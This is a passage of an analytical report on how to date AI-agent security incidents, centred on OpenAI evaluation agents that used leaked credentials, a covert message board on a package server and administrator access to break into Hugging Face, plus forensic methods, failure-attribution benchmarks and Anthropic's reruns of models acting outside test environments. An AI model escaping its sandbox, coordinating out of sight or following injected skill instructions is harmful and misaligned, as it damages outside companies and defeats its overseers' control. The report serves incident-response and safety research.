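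Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that the May probing was part of the July attack. OpenAI also has no evidence connecting the attack to the activity of 26 May, when agents in an unrelated workload used six exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. The earliest known contacts with Hugging Face therefore seem not to have contributed to the attack. The message board did contribute, although at first it affected nobody outside OpenAI. Dating the July incident from an agent's first contact with Hugging Face would link events only because they had the same target.

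The owner of a hijacked account could date the first damage to 13 May, 67 days before the alert, and treat it as part of a separate, smaller incident. For Hugging Face as a company, the same events are closer to precursors, since they showed that agents could misuse exposed credentials on its site two months before agents did so on a large scale.

These early dates could still change, because outside researchers have continued to find activity that the companies' first accounts left out. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, relied only on what the agents had left in public places. The July dates are more reliable because two companies with separate logs arrived at nearly the same times for the break-in.

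### The warnings before 19 July

People at OpenAI saw parts of this activity at least three times before the alert that led to its discovery.

Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

The second warning came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access, when a security monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside the research network. Investigators traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and understood that the agents were using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of evaluation were inside Hugging Face's systems.

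On 5 July, after the package server had failed, another alert led responders to an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. This time OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI believed this had fixed the problem and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

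OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that during the work of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were not aware of the message board or its significance. Another team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. The date OpenAI became aware could therefore be 26 May, 27 June or 5 July, depending on whose knowledge counts and how much they needed to know. The company has since promised clearer rules for escalating such findings.

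Wiedermann-Moeller told reporters that if OpenAI had spotted the behaviour in May, it could have stopped the much larger attack that followed.

Events after 5 July make this less certain. OpenAI found a serious compromise, repaired it and restarted the tests, but agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. A similar repair in May might have failed in the same way. The impossible tasks would have remained, and OpenAI found that they were a major reason agents began probing their surroundings.

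The case is stronger if the earlier response had gone beyond a repair. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June and keeping it stopped would have prevented the July runs. Removing the message board before 11 June could also have changed what the research model learned. OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that the sharing of unintended data between agents rose sharply over the run, and that the model was sometimes rewarded for probing infrastructure it was not supposed to touch. These findings make a link between the spring and July plausible, but they don't show that the same model trained without the board would have behaved differently. The 27 June decision is easier to assess because halting a run has a direct and predictable effect.

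The staff member's decision to let the run continue can't be the decisive step as defined earlier, because the definition covers only agents' actions. It is also hard to find an agent action that qualifies. On 9 July two agents independently gained control of the machines beneath their test containers, and on 11 July agents in separate evaluations reproduced the method that had first extracted Hugging Face's data. Hundreds of agents were sharing results, so correcting one might only have delayed the attack until another made the same discovery, whereas the decision to let the run continue had no such substitute.

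### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face found the intrusion with a system that uses AI to sort through its security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the attack earlier that week, after the intruder had spent a weekend moving through its systems. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model was behind the agents, or whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards removed or one that anybody could download.

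OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI already had the agents' traces but had not connected them with the attack. Reuters was therefore wrong to report in July that the two companies first spoke about the attack around 20 July.

OpenAI didn't connect the alert of 19 July to Hugging Face at the time either. The alert concerned unusual activity within OpenAI's own systems, where agents were gaining control of more of the research infrastructure. OpenAI has since concluded that the agents' actions against its infrastructure were not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

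Evidence the agents left behind linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. They had been storing stolen data and tools in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. The matching credentials alone might have meant that two attackers had found the same leaked passwords, but the other two matches made that very unlikely.

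Until then, Hugging Face, which had detected the attack within days, could not identify the attacker. OpenAI was running the attacker, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. On the narrowest reading, Hugging Face became aware of the incident around 13 July and OpenAI on 20 July.

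All the intervals in the table of candidate starts therefore end at an alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about the attack on Hugging Face. If they ended when OpenAI understood that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, each would be up to a day and a half longer. They might have been longer still if the agents had not touched OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, because activity there set off the alert. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name in its evidence, but it had not done so by 16 July.

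## Dating from the first compromise: the practice of security forensics

Hugging Face's staff had to stop the July intrusion before they knew who was behind it. Security investigators often work without knowing who the attacker is. They date an incident from the first compromise partly because they can look for how the attacker got in without knowing who it was.

The strongest reason for the rule is that deleting malware doesn't close the route it came by. An attacker who got in with a stolen password or a hostile skill can come back the same way. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists entry points among the things a response team may need to eliminate, along with malware and breached accounts. Finding and closing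 the entry point may still not be enough. OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used in June, and within two days the agents had found another.

The date of entry also limits how much an organisation can have lost. An intruder may have copied anything within reach, so a company that can't date the entry can't tell which records the intruder could have seen or which backups are clean. In the hypothetical case, a team that starts from the theft on Day 40 would search the logs only from then on. It would miss anything else the thief did with the token between Day 12 and Day 40, and it would have no reason to check whether other developers' agents had installed the same skill. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other signs of compromise can let an incident continue indefinitely on other machines.

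Investigators don't need a loss to call something an incident. The NIST guidance takes its definition from US federal law, under which an incident includes an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system. One of the guidance's examples is an attacker who obtains administrator credentials at a software provider, putting customers' data at risk. By that standard, the hypothetical case became an incident no later than Day 12, when the token left the company, whereas under the OECD's definitions it was only a hazard until Day 40.

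### How investigators build a timeline

Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to determine the sequence of events, the machines and data involved in each event, and the root causes. They don't explain how, because the techniques change too quickly for a fixed document. An older manual, NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, covers more of the procedure.

Investigators begin by preserving the evidence. They decide what to copy first by weighing how useful each source is likely to be, how soon it will disappear and how much effort it takes to get. A computer loses the contents of its memory when it is switched off, and many logs overwrite old entries with new ones. After copying a file, investigators check that the original and the copy have the same digest (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents), then work only on the copy. NIST points out that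 even switching on extra logging can alter the evidence and alert the intruder.

Investigators next align the clocks. Each machine stamps events with its own time, which may be a few minutes wrong or in a local time zone. Investigators look for an event that two machines recorded, such as a connection between them, and use the difference between the two timestamps to convert both logs to one standard time. Otherwise an effect can appear to come before its cause. For example, if a thief steals a token from a developer's laptop whose clock is ten minutes fast, and uses it on another machine within five minutes, the raw logs will show the token being used before it was stolen.

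After correcting the times, investigators merge the sources, because each usually records only part of what happened. In NIST's example, a network sensor links an event to a machine, the machine's audit log links it to a user account, and a third log shows what that account did.

They then pick an event they know to be bad and work backwards from it. This is called backtracking, and Cai and colleagues describe it as essentially dependence analysis, the search for earlier things that could have influenced a later one. Programs that automate this search on ordinary computers have existed since the early 2000s. The program keeps a list of suspect items, which at first contains only the bad file or process, and gives each item a cut-off time. It reads the log from the newest entry to the oldest. When it finds an event in which something affected a suspect item before that item's cut-off, it adds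 that thing to the list, with the time of the event as its cut-off.

The table applies this to the hypothetical case, with two harmless events added to the log.

| Day | Event in the merged log | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Someone logs in with the token and copies customer records | Yes | This is the known bad event |
| 20 | An update changes the skill's files | No | It came too late to affect what the agent read on Day 12 |
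| 12 | The agent sends out the token | Yes | The login on Day 40 used that token |
| 12 | The agent reads the skill's instructions | Yes | The text was in the agent's context when it sent the token |
| 5 | A backup program copies the skill's folder | No | It read the files but changed nothing in them |
| 0 | The agent installs the skill | Yes | The installation wrote the file that the agent later read |
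| 0 | The developer asks for the skill | Yes | The request led to the installation |

On a busy computer, one day's log can contain more than a million events, of which a few dozen matter. Investigators therefore tell the program to ignore files that many processes routinely read and write. This makes the result readable but may hide a real link.

The procedure also has no stopping rule, so it would continue past the developer's request to the web page where the developer had read about the skill. The investigator has to supply the rule. Under the definition of first compromise, the search ends at the installation, because that is the earliest event that brought in anything hostile.

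Each link still needs testing, because a dependency shows only that one thing could have affected another. The only connection between the login on Day 40 and the agent's action on Day 12 is that both involved the same token. If the developer had also pasted the token into an old email, the thief might have found it there, and the skill would be a separate problem. NIST tells analysts to try to prove or disprove every plausible explanation, and accepts "that no conclusion can yet be drawn" as a proper result.

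### How long intruders stay

Once investigators have dated the first compromise, they can calculate the dwell time, which is the number of days until someone detected the intruder. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases in which North Korean workers had got jobs under false identities. Over the longer term the overall median has fallen, from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

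The 2025 figures cover targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated that year, so they leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed or that companies handled themselves.

Dwell time depends as much on when the intrusion is discovered as on when it began. In 14% of the 2025 cases, and 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. A ransom note ends the dwell time just as an alert from the victim's own security team does. A short dwell time can therefore mean that the attacker wanted to be paid quickly, and this may explain some of the fall since 2015.

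These figures also mostly describe human intruders. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Nobody has a comparable median for agent incidents. Anthropic took 85 to 114 days to find the Opus 4.7 attacks. That is close to the espionage figure, but the reasons differ, because spies work to stay hidden and Anthropic already had the complete transcripts.

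### Tracing an intrusion through an agent

Much of this procedure carries over to agents, but some of it gets harder. Conventional break-ins often involve a software flaw that the investigator can find. Cai and colleagues point out that an application hit by prompt injection or memory poisoning needn't have a bug in the usual sense. It reads a web page or document through a legitimate function and passes the outside text on without checking it, so an investigator may find no faulty line of code.

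The model also makes dependencies much less informative. When an ordinary program copies one file into another, the new file depends on the old one and little else. An agent's next action depends on everything in its context window. If the agent had read 40 web pages, six files and a skill before it sent out the token, backtracking would flag all of them as possible causes. The investigator then has to read them and look for text that matches what the agent did.

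A third difficulty is that the trace and the program's code describe events at different levels. A trace might show that the agent consulted its knowledge base, but not which function loaded which document. In the GPT-Researcher example, the analyst could therefore use the log to rule out only the fifth of candidate function calls that could not have led to the logged messages.

#### How Origin narrows the search

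Origin, the tool that Cai and colleagues built for this problem, groups an application's functions by the kind of information they handle. One group takes in outside requests, another plans and acts, a third recalls stored material, and a fourth assembles the model's prompts. The developers first label the functions that deal directly with outside or stored information, which made up 2.4% to 8.9% of the functions in the five applications tested. Origin then classifies the rest by tracing how data could flow through the code.

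An analyst can then ask, for example, whether stored material can reach a prompt and, from there, an action. This query returns a map of the relevant code that is 6% to 36% of the size of the full map. A second query finds the path between two points on the smaller map.

Origin traced all eight test attacks correctly, using two queries for five of them and four for the other three. For comparison, the researchers gave three established code-analysis tools the correct entry point, so the tools only had to find the path from it to the damage. Across the eight attacks, they succeeded in one of 24 attempts.

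The result is strong, but the test was small and the researchers knew the right answers. Origin's sorting was also less accurate than its final answers. Depending on the application, it put between about an eighth and three-tenths of the functions in the wrong group. Those errors did not affect the final answers in these eight cases, but they could in others.

#### From a line of code to a date

A compromise entry point is a place in the code. How closely an investigator can date the compromise from it depends on how the attacker delivered the content. In the GPT-Researcher case, the entry point did not show when the document was poisoned, because the attacker had altered the document outside the application.

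In an attack on Quivr, a conversational assistant, the attacker poisoned its memory by sending it a chat message, and this affected a different user in a later session. The analyst traced each session separately, saw that one path ended and the other began at the same table of stored chats, and concluded that the entry point was the function that receives chat messages. In this case the hostile content had passed through the application itself, so if the application kept the time of each message, the analyst could date the first compromise exactly.

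#### Agents that choose their own next step

The agents that Cai and colleagues exclude have code that allows many possible orders of events, so an analyst can't tell from the code which tool brought in the malicious text. They found a partial exception in SWE-agent, a software-development agent that lets the model pick its next tool. Origin still worked there because the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside the part of the program where the model chose tools.

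They argue that most existing applications follow a fixed order. That may be true, but the agents in the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents did not, and neither does a typical coding agent. For such agents, an investigator has to rely on what the agent recorded at the time.

### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what one such agent, OpenClaw, leaves on a disk. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, had it perform one action at a time, and saved an image of the disk after each action. They then compared successive images to see which files had changed.

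| Record | What it can help to date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, reasoning text, tool calls and their results | Misses changes that people make outside the agent |
| List of skills saved with a session | The latest date by which a skill was installed | May be incomplete |
| Backups of the settings file | Changes in the model, permissions and channels | Gives only approximate dates |
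| Daily memory files | What the agent stored on a given day | Someone may have edited them since |
| History of scheduled tasks | Actions that no user message came before | Covers only scheduled work |
| Runtime log | Start and end of each tool call | OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours |

The session transcript is the richest of these. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and adds the time of deletion, so an investigator may recover both the contents and the time of the attempted deletion. The runtime log is a useful check on the transcript, because a tool call that appears only in the log suggests tampering. However, OpenClaw runs its clean-up routine at startup, so restarting the agent before copying the disk could destroy the older logs.

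Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw behaved differently from run to run, even when they held fixed everything they could control. Asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. A missing scheduled task therefore doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder, and an investigator who repeats a suspicious request can't expect to reproduce the original evidence. However, settings files, stored credentials and the pattern in which the program created files stayed the same across runs. This consistency favours dating from the first compromise, because installing a skill creates files, while a later decision to follow its instructions may appear only in the reasoning text.

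Once investigators have the records, they can ask where each action came from. Gruber and Hilgert propose four classes:

- **Instructed:** the user directly told the agent to do it.
- **Interpreted:** the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction.
- **Self-initiated:** the agent started it on its own.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

In the hypothetical case, the installation on Day 0 is plainly instructed. Sending the token on Day 12 is harder to classify, because the developer didn't ask for it and the agent was following someone else's text rather than acting unprompted. None of the three definite classes covers an action instructed by a third party, although such an action is central to a prompt injection. A fifth class for these actions would fix the problem. Without one, investigators may record them as self-initiated and so count an attack as the agent's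 own misbehaviour.

OpenClaw can start subordinate agents, and their transcripts record the main agent's instructions as user messages. An investigator who relies on the "user" label alone would mistake these instructions for a person's.

The study covered one version of one agent on one operating system and did not test how long the records last in ordinary use. But it shows that an agent that chooses its own steps can leave enough records on a disk to reconstruct much of what it did.

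### Earliest evidence and earliest event

The main weakness of dating from the first compromise is that investigators can date only what they find. The first compromise may have left no record, or somebody may have deleted it. Mandiant reports that intrusions using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. In an average case of that kind, the oldest surviving log entry would date from about 300 days after the break-in, and an investigator who took the first suspicious entry as the start would be wrong by at least that much.

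Agent cases have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Amazon attacker may have had access before the first hostile change on record, and agents may have written to OpenAI's package server before 20 April.

#### Installations that turn hostile later

An installation can also be harmless when it happens. Developers who installed the Amazon Q extension before July 2025 got a clean version, and the hostile prompt arrived later in a routine update, so for them the first compromise is the update.

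The first compromise is harder to date when a skill tells the agent to consult a web page. If the page's owner changes the page months after the skill is installed, no file on the developer's machine changes. The first compromise is then the agent's first visit to the altered page, and only the trace would record it. Investigators would still want the installation date, because removing the skill closes the route. But dating the start of the harm from installation would mean retroactively treating a harmless file as a compromise.

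#### How far back to go

Critics of the rule can argue for a much earlier date. The skill could steal the token only because the company had given its agents broad permissions, perhaps two years earlier. By that reasoning, the incident began when the company granted those permissions, or when it bought the agent.

Investigators distinguish a weakness from an entry. Nelson and colleagues ask for root causes as well as the sequence of events, and an old flaw belongs among the causes because it existed before anyone used it to get in. This works well when the investigator can date the entry. If the records don't show the entry, the investigator can't safely assume that it came after the software's maker announced the flaw. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers first exploited flaws an average of seven days before the patch was released.

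One criminal group can also use access that another group gained. Kutscher reports that 30% of ransomware operations in 2025 began through an earlier compromise, double the share in 2024. The rule dates these cases from the first group's entry, even if that group only infected a laptop through a malicious advertisement. Using the first group's entry rather than the second's rarely changes the date by much, because the median time between the two was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

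The OpenAI case raises a version of the problem specific to AI. Rebuilding the server didn't remove whatever the research model had learned from the earlier message board, because that was stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. No system log records this kind of influence. A learned habit also isn't hostile content that arrived at a particular moment, so the rule supports OpenAI's choice of 8 July.

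#### Reporting a range

When investigators can't determine the exact day of entry, they can report a limit instead. Suppose the company in the hypothetical case has lost its record of the installation, but a backup from two days before Day 0 doesn't contain the skill and the backup from Day 5 does. The company could conclude that the first compromise happened after the earlier backup and on or before Day 5. Without the earlier backup, it could claim only "on or before Day 5."

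Such a finding should also state when the surviving records begin. "No sign of entry before 1 May" is evidence against an earlier entry only if the logs start before that date, for example in January.

A range is often good enough for the cleanup. The company can restore its machines from the earlier backup, and it loses at most an extra week's work by not knowing the exact day of entry. A range is less useful when the company has to tell customers what happened. Mandiant warns that organisations without firm evidence may have to assume the worst and disclose a theft. That might mean writing to a few extra customers if the range is a week, but it could mean writing to all of them if the range is a year.

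## Dating from the agent's decisive step: causal attribution and its error rates

Restoring a machine from a clean backup removes a hostile skill but does not change the agent. In the hypothetical case, an agent that sent out a token because a skill told it to might do the same next month because of an email or a web page. To prevent that, engineers date the incident from the decisive step, the agent's own action that changed the outcome.

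The rule is also arguably fairer than assigning responsibility to whatever came first, which would blame people who did nothing wrong. The theft on Day 40 depended on many early events, including the company's purchase of the agent and the developer's request for the skill, and most of them were reasonable. The rule also works for incidents without an attacker, such as the Replit case, where harm can be dated from the agent's wrong command but there was no first compromise to date it from.

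The decisive step often comes before the visible harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the step that executes a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. If an engineer blocks only the final command, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing.

### The definition and what it assumes

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the standard definition of the decisive step in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They studied teams of agents that take turns on a shared task, so their definition identifies an agent as well as a step.

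| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ | The trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions in one run |
| (i, t) | A mistake that agent i makes at step t |
| Z(τ) | 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds |
| τ′ | The same run with a correct action in place of the mistake at step t |
| Δ(i, t) | 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, otherwise 0 |

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a *decisive error*. If a run contains several, Zhang and colleagues take the one with the lowest t.

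The hypothetical case has one agent, so only t matters. Let failure mean that somebody steals the customer records. The agent installs the skill at step 1 (Day 0), reads its instructions at step 2 and sends out the token at step 3 (both Day 12). A refusal at step 3 would have saved the records, so Δ = 1 there. Reading the instructions at step 2 was reasonable, because the task matched the skill's description. A refusal to install at step 1 would also have saved the records, but Δ applies only to mistakes, and the developer had asked for that skill. The decisive step is therefore step 3, on Day 12.

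Now suppose that company policy required the agent to scan every skill before installing it, and the agent skipped the scan. The installation then counts as a mistake, with Δ = 1 at step 1, so the decisive step moves to Day 0. The events are the same, so the 12-day difference comes entirely from a judgement about what counts as a mistake, which is an input to the formula.

The definition also assumes that the agent acts correctly after the correction, since Zhang and colleagues adjust its later actions "to ensure correctness". Suppose the agent had made a second, unrelated mistake by pasting the token into a public forum on Day 20. Under the definition, correcting the Day 12 mistake would save the records because the Day 20 action would be corrected too. But if the same agent carried on without that adjustment, it would still leak the token on Day 20, and correcting the Day 12 mistake would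 not save the records.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error differently, as the action that puts the system into a state from which failure inevitably follows. The installation doesn't meet this definition, even if it broke company policy, because the agent could still have refused on Day 12. Read literally, the definition also excludes Day 12, because somebody could have revoked the token before Day 40. Day 12 qualifies only if "inevitably" means that nothing the agent did later was going to prevent the loss.

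### Finding the step by reading the log

Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, Who&When, to test whether language models could find decisive errors. It has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs, from the hand-designed system Magentic-One, have up to 130 steps.

Three experts labelled the logs and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels. They discussed those labels until they agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a log.

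The formula selects the earliest decisive error by any agent, but the annotators were told to choose first the agent that had made the most serious mistake and then one of that agent's steps. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent. They also judged from the logs what a correction would have achieved, without rerunning the agents.

The first results were poor. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in one of three ways: reading the log all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. When GPT-4o read the short logs all at once, it found the right step about 13% of the time, worse than the 19% from random guessing. On logs of more than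 90 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

Ge and colleagues raised step accuracy to 29.35% later that year by borrowing spectrum analysis from software testing, where a line of code becomes more suspicious the more often failing tests run it. They reran each failed task several times, had a language model convert the logs into lists of actions and resulting states, and scored the original actions by how often they recurred. The method works only on tasks that an investigator can repeat, and an action that recurs in failed runs may still be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

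Newer models have since made a larger difference. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports step accuracies of up to 52.38% on the short logs and 39.29% on the long ones from prompting current models directly. These percentages imply test sets of 63 and 28 logs, so the best model's lead on the long logs is one log.

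| Method | Agent accuracy, short / long logs | Step accuracy, short / long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% / 12% | 19% / 4% |
| GPT-4o, best result in each column (Zhang and colleagues) | 54% / 55% | 26% / 9% |
| Spectrum analysis (Ge and colleagues) | – | 29% overall |
| Current models, best result in each column (Zheng and colleagues) | 67% / 82% | 52% / 39% |

Zheng and colleagues mainly asked whether small models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's internal activations. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe found the right step in 47.62% of the short logs, compared with 14.29% for the best prompt. Some of the gain may come from the probe learning how the annotators placed their labels, since it was trained on those labels and the prompted model was not.

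Other researchers structure the model's analysis. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace backwards from the step where the failure became visible through the information that step depended on, much as forensic backtracking does. They then use a model to mark where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected, and to assess which of up to four candidate repairs would have rescued the run. Their method beat the previous best step accuracy by 4.40 percentage points on the short logs and 3.45 on the long ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent and 50.0% in identifying the step after filtering irrelevant detail out of the logs.

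An investigator using these tools should therefore expect the named step to be wrong about half the time, and more often in long logs. The tools are still accurate enough for deciding where to look first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping humans in control of assigning causes, which seems right at this error rate.

### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

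Guessing the agent is easier than guessing the step because a log contains fewer agents than steps. Zheng and colleagues explain that agent accuracy is also more forgiving, because a model that picks the wrong step still gets credit if the agent that took it also took the decisive step.

Some of the remaining gap may come from labelling conventions. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found that many predictions were only one step away from the labelled step. It suggests that some models pick the observation that reveals an error, whereas the label marks the decision that caused it.

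Only the step helps date an incident. The hypothetical case has one agent, so naming the agent is trivial and doesn't help establish when the harm began. On the long logs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 4% to 43% when Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label. Five steps might take a minute in a ten-minute run, but in the hypothetical case an error of one step could shift the date by 12 days, the gap between steps 1 and 2.

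High scores can also reflect where the labelled steps fall in a benchmark's runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined customer-service runs in which the labelled step was usually the last one. Always answering "the last step" was right 88% of the time on one set of these runs and 96% on another. An investigator who applied the same rule to a real incident would date it from the final action.

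#### Ordinary failures and attacks

Most of these benchmarks contain ordinary task failures. The Who&When tasks are questions for general-purpose assistants, and the agents failed because they searched badly or reasoned wrongly. In an attack, the agent can complete its task and still do harm. The skill in the hypothetical case works as described, so a benchmark that checked only task completion would record Day 12 as a success and not check it for a decisive error. An investigator would have to define failure as the loss of the token or the records, and accuracy measured on wrong answers may not carry over to failures of that kind.

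Transcripts of successful attacks can mislead about causes because they partly reflect where a benchmark's designers placed the hostile content. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined 24,000 runs from an agent-safety benchmark. Replies from online services had delivered the hostile content in 84.9% of the successful attacks that could be classified, but the designers had put it there in 84.6% of the classified tasks. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference in how susceptible agents were to hostile content from services and from local files.

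### Testing a cause by rerunning the agent

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers define causes by what would have happened if an event had been different, but mostly guess at this from transcripts. They want anyone who blames an event in an agent's history to restore the agent to a saved state, change only that event and let the agent continue.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use reruns to score diagnoses. They collected 62 runs in which agents had failed at simulated back-office work, such as refunds and product recalls, and asked 13 models to choose one step in each run and supply a better action. For each diagnosis, they restored the environment to just before the chosen step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. For comparison, they did the same with the agent's original action.

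The comparison matters because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. When the researchers picked a step at random and replayed the original action there, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the comparison, more than a quarter of corrections that changed nothing would have looked decisive. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

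The reruns also show a problem with choosing the earliest decisive error. In one 44-step run, nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent succeeded in four or five reruns out of five. Two models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three out of five. When the original action was replayed, the agent succeeded in one rerun out of five at step 43 and in none at step 34. Both corrections helped, so the rule would select step 34, although correcting step 43 was more reliable. Δ can only be 0 or 1, so someone has to decide whether three successes in five count as turning failure into success. Canale and Soulis caution that an effective place to intervene need not be the earliest cause.

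*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reran agents from many points in 47 failed coding runs to estimate how likely they still were to succeed at each point. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. It came within the first five steps in four runs, and no run's outcome stayed open until the last step. This result doesn't contradict the customer-service one, because the tasks differ, but it is a reason to look well before the visible failure.

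A rerun can mislead investigators if the saved state it starts from is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states whose digests matched the originals exactly and compared what followed with the live run. When tools were set to fail at random 5% of the time, nine of the 24 diverged from the live run. At a 20% failure rate, 20 did. The restored copies still agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The final scores were the same with or without it, but an investigator reconstructing individual actions could have gotten them wrong.

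### What Anthropic's reruns showed

Anthropic first drew explanations from its models' reasoning text, then tested them by resampling. It reran the models from points in the incident transcripts, usually after editing the model's most recent input.

| Model and point | Change | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, action 58 | Evidence that the internet was real, or that it was fake | It acted outside the test environment in about 74–89%, whatever the evidence |
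| Mythos 5, action 67 | The same | It did so in about 45%, whatever the evidence |
| Mythos 5, same experiment | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder of the permitted targets, as the latest message | It stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
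| Internal research model, action 1238 | None | It stopped in 5.5% |
| Internal research model, action 1238 | A fictitious company name | It never stopped |
| Internal research model, action 1238 | Reasoning text asserting that the situation was real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7, during its attack | None | It acted against the real company in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7, during its attack | A domain record showing an established business | It did so in about 67% |
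| Opus 4.7, during its attack | A banner forbidding access | It did so in about 23%, almost always only reading |
| Opus 4.7, during its attack | An operator's note forbidding access | It never did so |

These results help separate when a harmful course became likely from when the model carried it out. Mythos 5 published its package around actions 1395 to 1450. At action 58, before it had done anything harmful, it was already acting outside the test environment in most reruns. At action 67, as it committed to the upload plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real made it more willing to say so but did not significantly change what it did. Dating the harm from publication would put it more than 1,300 actions after the model set out on that course.

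Anthropic tested only a few places in each transcript, so the reruns don't show exactly where the probability first rose. The rates also depend on the test. When the company sampled only the next turn at action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time, compared with the 45% recorded over five turns with a different measure.

The reminders suggest that the model's course became harder to change as it continued. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely. If a few turns of a model's own activity can weaken an instruction this much, the harm may have become likely gradually, with no single action whose correction would reliably have prevented it.

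A trace can also make a lucky outcome look dependable. At action 1238, the internal research model recognised a real company and stopped, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns of up to ten actions. Someone reading only the trace would naturally infer that recognition led it to stop. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the attack could have gone on indefinitely.

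In one experiment relevant to the shutdown that preceded that model's attack, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target offline. An engineer would do better to fix the lack of an exit than any one of the model's later actions, but it falls outside the definition because it was the test builders' choice.

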